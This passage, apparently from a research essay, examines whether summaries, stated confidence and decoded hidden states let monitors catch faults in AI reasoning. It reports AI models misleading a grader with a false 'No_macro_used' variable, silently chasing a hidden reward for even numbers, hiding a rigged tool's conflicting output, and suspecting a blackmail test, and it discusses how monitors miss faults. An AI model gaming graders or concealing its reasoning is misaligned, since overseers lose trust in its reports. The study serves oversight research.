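A statement such as "The model was 90 percent confident" could refer to the final answer, one reasoning step or the method, and the model's confidence in each can differ widely.

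Suppose the model that guessed a patient's weight to calculate a drug dose gives even odds to 68 and 72 kilograms, and both weights round to two tablets. It has 1 bit of uncertainty about the weight and none about the answer. Now suppose doctors set the dose of this drug by kidney function, not weight. The model's method is wrong, but you can't tell this from its uncertainty about the weight or the answer. Sampling the answer again wouldn't help if every run uses the same method, because the model will answer "two tablets" every time.

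Small uncertainties about steps can also add up to a large uncertainty about the answer. If a calculation has ten independent steps and each is 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A summary that describes every step as "very likely" correct would be accurate but would still make the answer look more certain than it is.

Doubt about the method combines with doubt about the calculation as follows:

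P(right) = P(sound) · P(right | sound) + P(unsound) · P(right | unsound)

If the method has a 70 percent chance of being sound and the calculation is 98 percent reliable when it is, the answer has about a 69 percent chance of being right (0.7 × 0.98), assuming an unsound method never gives the right answer. A summary that reports 98 percent would be correct about the calculation, but a reader would probably take that figure as the confidence in the answer.

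SelfReflect concerns the final answer. For a single step, researchers can compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at that point. Neither measurement tests the method, so a reader who doubts the method needs a description of what the model did.

### Uncertainty during latent reasoning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, recorded the entropy of each latent step in Qwen3-14B by projecting the step's final hidden state onto the vocabulary. Their system reasons latently first and then writes out the rest of the solution. In the version that needs no training, each final hidden state supplies the next input, much as in Coconut.

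On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, average entropy tended to rise during the latent phase. In written reasoning, by contrast, entropy is often high at the start of a sentence and falls as the earlier words limit what can follow. Individual problems departed widely from the average. In some, entropy peaked early and then settled, while in others it stayed low until shortly before the end or remained unstable throughout. Entropy values also differed by more than a factor of ten between problems.

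Reporting only the final entropy would hide these differences. For example, two runs with entropies of 1, 6, 1 and 1, 1, 1 would both end at 1, but the first would include a step as uncertain as a choice among about 400 equally likely tokens (using natural logarithms). To find where the reasoning became uncertain, a monitor would need the whole sequence, or at least the location and height of its peak.

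The meaning of the peaks is less clear. Li and colleagues interpret the rise as a broad search that the written phase then checks, but they don't claim that entropy fully explains the latent phase. Entropy here measures uncertainty about the next token, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that competing tokens are often just punctuation marks. The rise could also come from feeding an untrained model inputs unlike any it has received. However, the most probable token often ends up being one that marks the end of a text, which suggests that the states haven't drifted at random.

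The researchers also used entropy to decide when the model should start writing. The model starts when the entropy exceeds 7 or an end marker becomes the most probable token. On AIME 2025, this raised accuracy from 70.0 to 73.3 percent, about one more problem out of 30, and used a third fewer tokens. As the varied profiles suggest, a single threshold works poorly for some problems.

Low entropy didn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In one problem, the model had to count the ways to fill the top three rows of a Sudoku grid, which consist of three blocks side by side. The entropy never rose above 1.625 during the latent phase. The model then wrongly wrote that the third block is fully determined once the first two are filled. The first two blocks determine which numbers go in each row of the third but not their order, which leaves 6³ = 216 ways to arrange it. The model's final answer, a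 figure derived from the count, was 66 instead of 81. The same model answered correctly when it used ordinary written reasoning.

The summary "The model was confident throughout the latent phase" would have been true by this measure. The written sentence about the third block would have let a reader find the mistake.

### Stated and internal confidence

Many summaries would have to rely on the model's stated confidence. The strongest evidence against doing so comes from *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), in which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared the rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.135, so a straight line fitted to the data would explain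 only about 2 percent of the variation.

The correlation was 0.48 across averages for whole tasks and models, which would mislead anyone judging individual answers. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt made models state higher confidence and weakened the link between that confidence and the probabilities. Telling a model to report its final-layer probabilities brought no significant improvement.

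Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. Many ratings cluster near the top of the scale, so different internal probabilities produce the same number. If a model gives a rating of "9 out of 10" at both 55 and 98 percent, the reviewer of the server system can't use the rating to tell the two cases apart. The internal probabilities also cluster, especially in models trained to follow instructions, which further lowers the correlation between them and the ratings. These probabilities are also an imperfect measure of confidence.

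The ratings can still be useful. In a small test on GPT-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and chose the final answer by vote. Accuracy was 73.1 percent with equal votes, 75.3 percent when votes were weighted by three phrases such as "moderately confident", and 78.3 percent when they were weighted by ratings from 0 to 10. The finer scale kept more of the ranking between strong and weak answers, though the test covered only one model.

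*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides the best evidence that stated confidence has an internal basis. The researchers examined Gemma 3 27B's hidden states just before it answered multiple-choice questions. These states explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in the model's stated confidence than a separate calibrated measure of confidence did alone, and 45 points more of the variance in the calibrated measure than stated confidence did. States from before the model read the answer options predicted almost nothing. The two measures therefore seem to draw on different parts of a richer internal signal.

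*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence only reflects the probabilities of its answer tokens or comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. Research described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports a separate evaluation. It found that models compute their confidence while they answer, store it at positions next to the answer and retrieve it when asked, and that the stored signal explains more than the token probabilities do.

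These findings are compatible with the low correlation, because a model's stated confidence can depend on something real inside the model and still be a poor guide to the probability of its answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites tests on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time. On the same questions, linear probes on the models' hidden states could distinguish right answers from wrong ones moderately well, while the stated confidence was close to useless.

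Training may narrow the gap. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) cites research in which writing out a chain of thought improved stated confidence, and newer methods that reward a model when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Such rewards could make stated confidence a better predictor of accuracy without making it a better description of the model's internal reasoning.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) used probes to recover well-calibrated probabilities from a forecasting model whose stated forecasts distorted them. The probes also indicated that the model's forecast was largely fixed before it began to write its reasoning. A summary that described the model as becoming more certain with each piece of evidence would match the written reasoning but misrepresent when the model reached its conclusion.

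## Considerations taken up and then dropped

A model can also take up an idea and then not use it. Suppose a coding model has to repair a program so that it passes a set of visible tests. Partway through, its hidden states represent the shortcut of hardcoding the tests' expected outputs. The finished program contains no hardcoding, and the summary reads, "The model found the faulty loop and corrected it." The summary is true but omits the shortcut, and a reviewer may still need to know what happened to it.

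### Rejected, faded and unmentioned considerations

If the model considered the shortcut and rejected it, the reviewer needs to know why. A model that rejected it because the user wanted a working program will probably do so again, but one that rejected it because someone was likely to read the code might cheat when it expects no one to look.

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that Kyle is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it blackmails him. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, it declines to, and its written reasoning never mentions that the scenario might be a test. But the decoder's text for the model's hidden states includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that suspicion contributed to the refusal, the refusal is weaker evidence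 of how the model would act in a real situation. The researchers can't confirm the suspicion directly, because nobody can observe what the model believed.

A model can also stop favoring an option without deciding to reject it. Hao and colleagues switched a Coconut model from latent reasoning to words partway through a ProsQA puzzle. After one latent step, the most probable next category was "lempus", at 0.33, and the model wrote a path to an irrelevant category. After two, the most probable was "rorpus", at 0.87, on a different branch, and the model solved the puzzle. These probabilities don't show that the model examined "lempus" and found a fault with it, so a summary saying that it "ruled out lempus" would describe a decision without evidence for it. A reviewer has less reason to rely on such a shift than on a reasoned rejection, because the model might favor the dropped option on a slightly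 different input. The probabilities also may not show what produced the answer, since Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-2 solves these puzzles equally well without its latent steps.

Finally, a consideration can shape the result but be left out of the summary. Suppose the coding model detected that the tests never use negative numbers and therefore left the program broken for them. The sentence about the faulty loop is still true, and the program passes the tests, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the gap will trust the program with negative numbers.

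### What remains when the report begins

A report written at the end can draw only on what the system still holds, which is mainly the text and the key-value cache. At each layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at each position and stores them in the cache. Vectors computed at later positions are compared with the keys to determine how much of each value to use. If the cache no longer contains any trace of an early state, the model's report of that state can only be a guess. A separate summarizer that receives only text has no access to the cache.

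Coconut keeps all its latent steps. When the model writes its answer, its input sequence is

[question] [start marker] h₁, h₂, …, h_k [end marker] [words written so far]

where h₁ to h_k are the latent steps. Each has its own position and its own cache entries, so later steps don't overwrite earlier ones, and a report could in principle use any of them.

The steps may still not contain the history that a reader wants. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tests CODI, which feeds its latent steps back in the same way, on chains of operations in which each operation uses the previous result. It reports that on four-step chains the latent states contained all the intermediate results. On chains of seven and nine steps, the researchers could easily read only the last result before the answer. They projected the states onto the vocabulary, which could miss results stored in another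 form. If the earlier results were absent, a model that listed all nine steps afterwards would have to work those results out again from the question.

Recurrent-depth models such as Huginn-3.5B replace their state at every loop and start each new token from fresh random noise. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's last state, which saved one or two loops but didn't recover the earlier states.

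Traces of the earlier loops can survive in the cache. With a full cache, as *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) explains, a new token's fifth loop reads the keys and values from the fifth loop of every earlier token, and so on for each loop. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) describes this as the conventional arrangement. Because its memory use grows with every loop, engineers look for ways to store less:

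| System and cache setting | What a later token can still read |
|---|---|
| Coconut | Every latent step |
| Huginn-3.5B, full cache | Keys and values from all 32 loops |
| Huginn-3.5B, room for 16 loops | Keys and values from loops 17 to 32 |
| Ouro, last loop only | Keys and values from the last of 4 loops |

If the cache has room for 16 loops, loop 17 overwrites loop 1, and so on. Geiping and colleagues found no loss on a conversation benchmark even with room for only four. Ouro, a looped model described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), needed the caches of all four loops while reading the prompt. While it generated text, keeping only the last loop's cache barely changed its accuracy on grade-school math problems (78.85 percent, compared with 78.92), but keeping only the first loop's cut it to 18.73 percent. *Closing the Loop* (2026), however, reports that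 the same approach harmed long reasoning traces in a larger model, where it was safer to keep the first loop's cache separate and share one cache among the other three. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a design that discards what the loops write to the cache and stores one entry per layer.

An engineer who chooses a cache setting by its effect on accuracy could therefore delete the record of how the model reached its answers without noticing any harm. The early loops may be the worst to lose. Du and colleagues observed that Huginn's states change abruptly at first and settle later, and they suggest that the early changes reflect searching or backtracking. They also trained a classifier to predict from the trajectory whether the answer would be right. It improved as they gave it more steps, then leveled off, which they take as a sign that the whole trajectory carries information.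 But each longer trajectory also included a later state, so the test doesn't show how much the early states added.

Storing hidden states for a decoder avoids the problem, but whoever runs the model must decide in advance which ones to save, because the loops overwrite the states as they run.

### Reports during the process and afterwards

People's reports of their own thinking also leave things out. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can reliably report only what they attended to, while it is still in short-term memory. Even people who think aloud leave out whatever they didn't attend to, including steps that practice has made automatic. Those who report afterwards also remember little detail about any one problem if they have solved many similar ones. When asked for their reasons or their general method, people may infer an answer instead of remembering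 one. Ericsson and Simon give more weight to a person who describes a specific subgoal that fits the other evidence than to one who only agrees to having used subgoals.

Later experiments mostly support this ranking. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision reported more, and revealed more about its steps, than people who spoke afterwards. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in the later reports on all four. But thinking aloud also changed accuracy, raising it by 20 percentage points in a choice between gambles and lowering it by 14 in mental addition. Writing a trace similarly affects a language model's reasoning, because the model reads its own words back, and making a Coconut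 model write early cuts its latent reasoning short. A decoder working from copied states doesn't change the reasoning, but it can invent details, as people do when they report afterwards.

### A reward for even numbers

During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true in its script. According to the decoder's text, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work and meant the variable to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output. Anyone who read the script could find the false variable, but the decoder's text is the only source for the motive.

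Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting with Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, while the system prompt contained a short formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

In the decoder's text, the model noted that even numbers earned a reward and suspected that this was an alignment test. It was weighing odd and even answers and had not settled on either. A summary such as "The model chose a number in the requested range" would omit the reward, the suspicion and the odd-numbered alternative.

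To check the decoder's text, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the hidden state at the end of the formula. As in the rabbit and mouse experiment, they used the edit to shift the model's state at that token, here averaging the shift over five descriptions. They repeated this ten times. Odd answers became more common than with a random change, and the model still always answered with a number. In the earlier experiment, the edited text contained "mouse", the word they hoped the model would produce, so the edit might simply have promoted that word. Here the inserted word was "penalty", and the effect was a shift from even numbers to odd ones.

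This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. Comparing answers with and without the formula had already shown that the formula mattered, and the edit shows that the decoder's text captured something about how it mattered. The edit doesn't confirm that the model weighed both kinds of answer, because it changed the reward and not the alternatives. It also doesn't test whether the model suspected an evaluation. If the model did weigh an odd answer, nobody knows whether it rejected that answer because of the reward or the answer just faded from its reasoning.

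The behavior is also fragile. The size of the reward in the formula and small details of the prompt both strongly affected how often the model gave even numbers. The researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface, and they call the setting a toy.

### A tool that returned 492

The other case came from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine, a user asks the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The correct answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the system prompt, the user can't see the tool's output and the model must report results accurately. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

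The decoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The text referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual learned features in the model contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and one for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, but the feature for 91 contributed more.

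The graph supports the claim that the model calculated the answer early and that this answer prevailed over the tool's result. That looks more like one signal outweighing another than like a decision to reject the tool, though the graph can't rule out a decision. The graph also doesn't show whether the model meant to hide the conflict. The lack of earlier references to deception is only weak evidence that it didn't, because decoders miss things. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but even the descriptions decoded from hidden states right next to those words didn't mention the suspicion.

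The user got the right number but was misled about the tool. Someone who asked for the calculation to check whether the tool worked would conclude that it did. Adding the sentence "The tool returned 492, but my own calculation gives 491" would have prevented this.

### Which dropped items belong in a summary

The obvious objection to reporting dropped material is that most of it is irrelevant. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written chain of reasoning serve only to make it fluent. In Soft Thinking, the alternatives the model passes over are often punctuation marks. A full list would also be too long to review easily. At about 500 tokens of description for each hidden state, a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text, with many false details, and a reviewer could easily miss a single line about cheating.

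The objection holds against listing every dropped consideration, but it doesn't justify omitting all of them. A summarizer should check each one and include it if it would have changed the result or if it reveals a disposition the reviewer cares about.

To judge whether a consideration changed the result, one should compare the actual run with one in which the consideration never came up. Comparing it with a run in which the model chose a rejected option would make nearly every rejected option count as having changed the result, because choosing differently usually leads to a different result.

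| Item | Did it change the result? | Does it reveal a relevant disposition? | Include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alternative bracket in Soft Thinking | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| "Lempus" in the Coconut puzzle | Unknown | No | Only if a test shows an effect |
| Hardcoding, considered and declined | No | Yes | Yes, with the reason |
| The reward for even numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tool's result of 492 | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

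The model would probably have answered 491 without the tool, so a summary that included only what changed the result would omit the conflict. Such a summary would also omit cheating that a model considered and declined.

As the reward experiment shows, researchers can measure an item's effect by changing the item inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. They also need to make random changes for comparison. When researchers edited supposed mistakes out of Gemma's hidden states, random edits corrected almost as many answers as the targeted edits did. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't prove that the item was irrelevant, since the edit may have failed. A model writing its own summary can't run this test, so it has to estimate the effect.

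Removing one item at a time can also miss considerations when any one of them is enough to produce the same behavior. If a model leaves a user's files alone both because the user asked it to and because it suspects a test, removing either consideration may change nothing, so each would seem irrelevant. Yet the model might delete the files if both were absent. The suspicion still belongs in the summary because it shows something about how the model is disposed to act.

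Reviewers have to say in advance which dispositions they care about, such as cheating on tests, misleading users or behaving differently under observation. The summary should then describe what happened to each relevant consideration no more definitely than the evidence allows. Writing "The model considered hardcoding and rejected it because the user wanted a general solution" attributes a decision and a reason to the model. If the hidden states show only that the option became less prominent, the accurate summary is "Hardcoding was a candidate early on and later disappeared, with no sign of a decision." Providers' summaries may leave out dropped options even when the model wrote about them.

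## Which level of description exposes which fault

How much detail a reader needs to catch a fault depends on the fault. Sometimes the answer alone is enough, but a summary that mentions every abandoned idea that matters can still leave out a wrong number.

### One wrong dose at four levels

A child weighs 40 pounds (18.1 kilograms) and needs a drug at 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the right dose is about 272 milligrams. The model treats the 40 as kilograms and gets 40 × 15 = 600 milligrams. It then checks this dose against the maximum of 1,000 milligrams, and the dose passes.

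One can describe this reasoning at four levels:

| Level | What it contains | The dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The result | "Give 600 mg." |
| Strategy | The aim, the method and the main source of the answer | "Computed the dose from body weight and checked the maximum." |
| Steps | Every premise, operation and intermediate result | "Weight: 40 kg. 40 × 15 = 600 mg. 600 is below 1,000. Give 600 mg." |
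| Steps with rejected alternatives and weights | The steps, plus what else the model considered and how strongly | "Weight: 40, in kilograms (0.7) or pounds (0.3). Went with kilograms without checking the unit." The other steps follow. |

The strategy sentence is true but doesn't reveal the error. It may reassure a reader because it mentions a check. But the maximum only catches weights above 66.7, so any child under 66.7 pounds could get 2.2 times the right dose without the check catching it.

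A reader with the child's chart can see that the "40 kg" in the steps should be 40 pounds, but without the chart the calculation looks sound.

The fourth level isn't needed to find the wrong dose, but it helps explain the error. The remedy depends on whether pounds never came up as a possible unit in the model's reasoning, or came up but didn't change the calculation.

A summary can mix levels of description. "Computed the dose from a body weight of 40 kg and checked the maximum" still describes the strategy, but the added body weight lets a reader catch the error. Such summaries are hard to write because the writer has to know which detail to add.

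### Six faults

The same case can illustrate other faults:

| Fault | Coarsest level that exposes it | What the account would include |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | Steps | "18.1 × 15 = 227" |
| Unsupported premise | Steps | "Weight: 40 kg" |
| Use of a leaked answer | Strategy | "Copied the dose from an answer key in the file" |
| Pursuit of another goal | Strategy | "Chose a dose that would use up a whole vial" |
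| Premature commitment | Steps with rejected alternatives | "Settled on kilograms before reading the unit and never went back to pounds" |
| Overconfidence | Steps with weights | "Kilograms 55 percent, pounds 45 percent", followed by an answer with no hedge |

These levels follow from what each kind of account contains, and they assume that the account is truthful and that the reader can't check the answer independently. If a model copies a dose from an answer key but the summary describes a calculation from body weight, the reader can't detect the copying at the strategy level. Overconfidence can also be detected without any account of the reasoning, by comparing the model's stated confidence with how often it is right across many answers. That comparison shows a general tendency, but not whether the model was nearly undecided about this particular dose.

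### Why an aim fits in one sentence and a slip doesn't

If a model chose a dose to use up a vial, and that aim is present in its hidden states, a writer with access to them can name the aim in one sentence. A misread weight takes more detail to expose. If the model had detected the mistake, it would have corrected the dose, so its own report can't be expected to include "I mistook pounds for kilograms." At most, the report can give the weight the model used, and the reader has to notice the error. Because the model can't identify which line contains the error, it has to include all of them. A separate summarizer could check the working and report the error in one sentence, but it would then be doing the monitor's job.

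Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, while admitting that a user's suggestion influenced the answer may take one sentence. They trained three open models to write shorter traces and ran two tests on the models.

The first test added an influence, such as a note that most colleagues favored a certain wrong diagnosis. A monitor that read only the trace had to tell whether the influence had changed the answer. The shortened traces mentioned such influences about as often as the originals did, but very heavy compression could make detection worse.

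The second test had other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions, with and without a trace to read. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provided:

gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the trace raised accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain would be 30 percent, because 6 points is 30 percent of the 20 points that were missing. The gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. For Olmo3-7B, one method shortened the trace by about 70 percent and cut the gain from 38.4 percent to about 21 percent.

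There is good evidence that short traces still show improper influences, but these results don't show that short traces lose the reasoning steps. The lower gains came mainly from models that had become less consistent, answering the same question differently on different attempts, and no trace could make up for that. On Qwen3-8B, one method cut the trace by 65 percent while the gain rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent.

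The inconsistency also reveals a fault that none of the four levels covers. Before the training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1 percent of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of attempts for patients in the diabetic range and in about a quarter of attempts for patients with normal glucose, but its traces still gave raised glucose as the main risk factor. Each trace could look reasonable alone, so a reader would have to compare several runs to see that the model no longer followed its stated rule reliably.

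### Checking the answer instead

Anyone with the child's chart and a calculator can find that 600 milligrams is wrong without reading the model's reasoning. An account of that reasoning is then useful only for finding the cause. Checking the answer works if the check is reliable and the fault changes the answer. Suppose another child does weigh 40 kilograms, so 600 milligrams is correct. A model that chose the dose to use up a 600-milligram vial would pass the check, but might overdose the next patient.

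In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trusted answer helps a monitor. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult physics questions and asked eight language models to find the first false step, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, giving monitors the correct one raised the share of solutions they flagged as faulty by 30 percentage points. Another 24 solutions had the right final answer but an error in the reasoning. For these, the share fell by 8 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3, so there is no evidence that the answer helped.

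Yeadon and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed. Monitors that had both the reasoning and the final answers averaged 0.796. Comparing final answers alone would have scored 0.888, but it would have found none of the 24 hidden errors.

In 22 of the 24 solutions, the model had abandoned or repaired the faulty reasoning, or the final answer didn't depend on it. In the other two, the model reached the right answer by luck. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which was also correct for the frequency. A reader needed to see that argument to decide whether to trust the model with the next question, though not to get the right answer to this one.

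Monitors catch fewer faulty solutions with a wrong reference answer than with none. When Yeadon and colleagues told monitors that a solution's incorrect answer was correct, the share of faulty solutions they flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no reference answer. In 98 of the 177 cases where a monitor had found the exact first error unaided, it passed the solution as error-free after being given the wrong reference. Wrong reference answers do occur in practice. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions from the benchmark they used and judged 16 of the official answers wrong or physically unsound.

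### Sufficient for the fault

The dose example shows what a sufficient summary needs when the question is whether a particular fault occurred. Let Y be whether it did, and let P be everything else the reader has, including the prompt and the chart. With Z as the latent trajectory, the summary S is sufficient for that fault when

I(Z;Y | S,P) = 0

S can meet the condition even if it describes the trajectory incompletely, so that H(Z|S) > 0. A reader who has the chart can tell from "used a weight of 40 kg" whether the model misread the weight, even though almost everything else about the trajectory remains unknown.

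The formula includes P because a summary that is sufficient for one reader can be useless to another. A reader without the chart can't spot the mistake from "used a weight of 40 kg". A reader who has the chart and knows the dosing rule may not even need that summary, since 600 ÷ 15 = 40 shows the weight the model probably used.

For several faults, the condition has to hold for all of them together. Six yes-or-no facts contain at most six bits, so in theory six yes-or-no answers would cover the fault table. In practice, the writer often doesn't know whether a fault occurred and has to include the evidence, which takes more space than a yes or no.

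### Missing information and unused information

A summary can be sufficient for an ideal reader and still fail a real monitor. Anwar and colleagues separate what a written trace lacks from what a monitor fails to do with it, and the same division applies to summaries. They first limit how much a trace C can help a perfect monitor:

accuracy gain ≤ √(2 · I(Y;C|P))

The gain is how much better a perfect monitor does with the trace than with only the prompt. If a trace adds 0.02 nats of information about the fault (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

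A real monitor can then fall short of the perfect one. Anwar and colleagues treat its work as two tasks: predicting from the trace what the model will output, and judging whether that output has the fault. Their second limit is

accuracy shortfall ≤ √(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap measures how far the monitor's predictions of the output are from the model's real probabilities. Despite its name, it reflects the monitor misreading the trace, not information missing from the trace. Elicitation error measures how far the monitor's judgment of the fault is from the correct one, once the output is known.

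In the dose case, information is missing if the account omits the child's weight. If the account uses a shorthand the monitor can't follow, the monitor has an information gap. If the monitor reads "40 kg" correctly but doesn't recognize 600 milligrams as an overdose for this child, it makes an elicitation error.

The remedies also differ. A monitor can reduce its information gap by learning from examples of the monitored model's traces and outputs, and a copy of that model used as the monitor has no gap. But a copy might make the same mistake about the child's weight. Reducing elicitation error requires a more capable monitor, more computation or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in coded text. Latent reasoning could change that, because a decoder's description of a hidden state may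 be much harder to interpret than ordinary written steps.

Li and colleagues describe a jury of language models that failed to use the information it was given. The jury had the full trace and a reference answer, but marked only 4 of 34 incorrect security analyses as incorrect. One analysis claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, but the overflow can't happen that way because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A human expert with the same materials rejected the claim. Agreement between two people grading one model's analyses was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the jury's agreement with either of them was only about 0.15.

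More text may give a real monitor the missing fact, but also make that fact harder to find or easier to explain away. Anwar and colleagues don't claim that detail trades one kind of error for the other, and their formulas give only upper limits. But *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that a monitor caught some violations when it read only the answer and missed them when it also read the model's reasoning.

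More detail also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a monitor objects to 2 percent of sound steps, independently each time, it will object to 18 percent of sound 10-step accounts and 64 percent of sound 50-step accounts. Finding the faulty step is also hard. When they weren't given the correct answer, the monitors tested by Yeadon and colleagues identified the exact first error in only 26 percent of faulty solutions. In a small pilot, human annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step.

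Fuller accounts don't have to be harder to read. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat by hardcoding test results, and rewarded it for passing the tests and for looking honest to a monitor. The resulting traces were easy to read but incomplete. A grading model gave them 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but 1.7 for coverage, meaning how completely they explained the output. Adding a reward for traces that carry more information about the output raised coverage to 2.6 and left legibility almost unchanged. The monitor also became more accurate.

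### Fixed summaries and follow-up questions

A fixed summary takes the least work to provide, because the provider chooses one level of detail and every reader gets the same short text. At the strategy level, it misses slips, false premises, premature commitment and overconfidence. A provider that knows the task can catch more faults by requiring certain details, such as every input with its unit and source. That would expose the misread weight and add only a few words, but it would still miss faults that nobody anticipated when choosing the required details.

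If readers can ask questions, they can choose which details they need after reading the summary. A pharmacist who reads "computed the dose from body weight" can ask which weight and unit the model used, and the answer "40 kg" exposes the error. Asking whether the model checked the maximum dose would instead get a true yes, which reassures the pharmacist but leaves the error hidden. Questioning takes the reader time and requires someone to store the trace or the hidden states. It also misses faults that nobody asks about, and decoders make things up most often when they give specific answers.

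### Layered views

A layered view starts with the strategy and lets the reader open any part to see its steps. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a view for long written traces. It cuts a trace into small units, often at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and a language model groups neighboring units into larger blocks. The top layer shows how these blocks connect, including where the model broke up the problem, checked a result or backed out of a failed approach. Opening a block shows the facts, operations and assumptions inside it.

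In the dose example, the top layer might contain one block for calculating the dose and another for checking it against the maximum. The reader would find "40 kg" by opening the calculation block, but might not open it after seeing that the check had passed.

A trace from the system's test set shows the same risk. While computing the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle, it evaluates the integral of x from 0 to ½ as ¼ instead of ⅛. The top layer labels this part "intermediate answer", so a reader would have to read the text inside to find the error. The final answer, ¼, is correct, so checking it wouldn't expose the error either.

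ReasoningLens also has an automatic error detector. The researchers tested it on 130 traces into which a language model had inserted errors, with people checking the results. The table gives the percentage of errors it found when running on the best and weakest of five language models:

| Kind of error | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, such as harmful content | 97.0 | 93.9 |
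| Overthinking, such as needless repetition | 88.3 | 84.5 |
| Formal, such as wrong arithmetic | 86.0 | 41.9 |
| Knowledge, such as a false fact | 66.7 | 38.1 |
| Logical, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow | 48.2 | 25.9 |

Even with the full trace available, the best version missed more than half of the logical errors. Harmful content is often visible in a single passage, while a logical error may be visible only when the reader compares several passages. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

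Producing the view requires several language-model passes over the trace, and the reader still has to choose what to open. The top layer marks backtracking, so written alternatives remain visible, but the system can't recover alternatives or weights that the model never wrote down. For latent reasoning, the system would need a reliable description of every step before it could build the layers.

Layout can affect how many faults people find even when the level of detail stays the same. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students solutions to grade-school math problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. The interactive formats added a short summary of the problem and controls for moving through the steps. Students who read plain text identified the faulty step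 66 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for those who saw the steps as an interactive diagram.

Students' accuracy at judging whether a solution was right rose from 73.5 to 85.6 percent, but that figure is less informative because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90 percent. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which suggests a reporting mistake. The better layouts seem useful, but how much they help is less certain than the percentages imply.

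### Letting the model choose what to write

A model can also learn which parts of its reasoning to write out. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, call their version VITAL. At each position, a small added network computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the current hidden state h:

next input = embedding of a written token, if g ≥ 0.5
next input = h, otherwise

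The second case is a latent step like those in Coconut. The choice is therefore made token by token, so a single line of reasoning can be partly written and partly latent.

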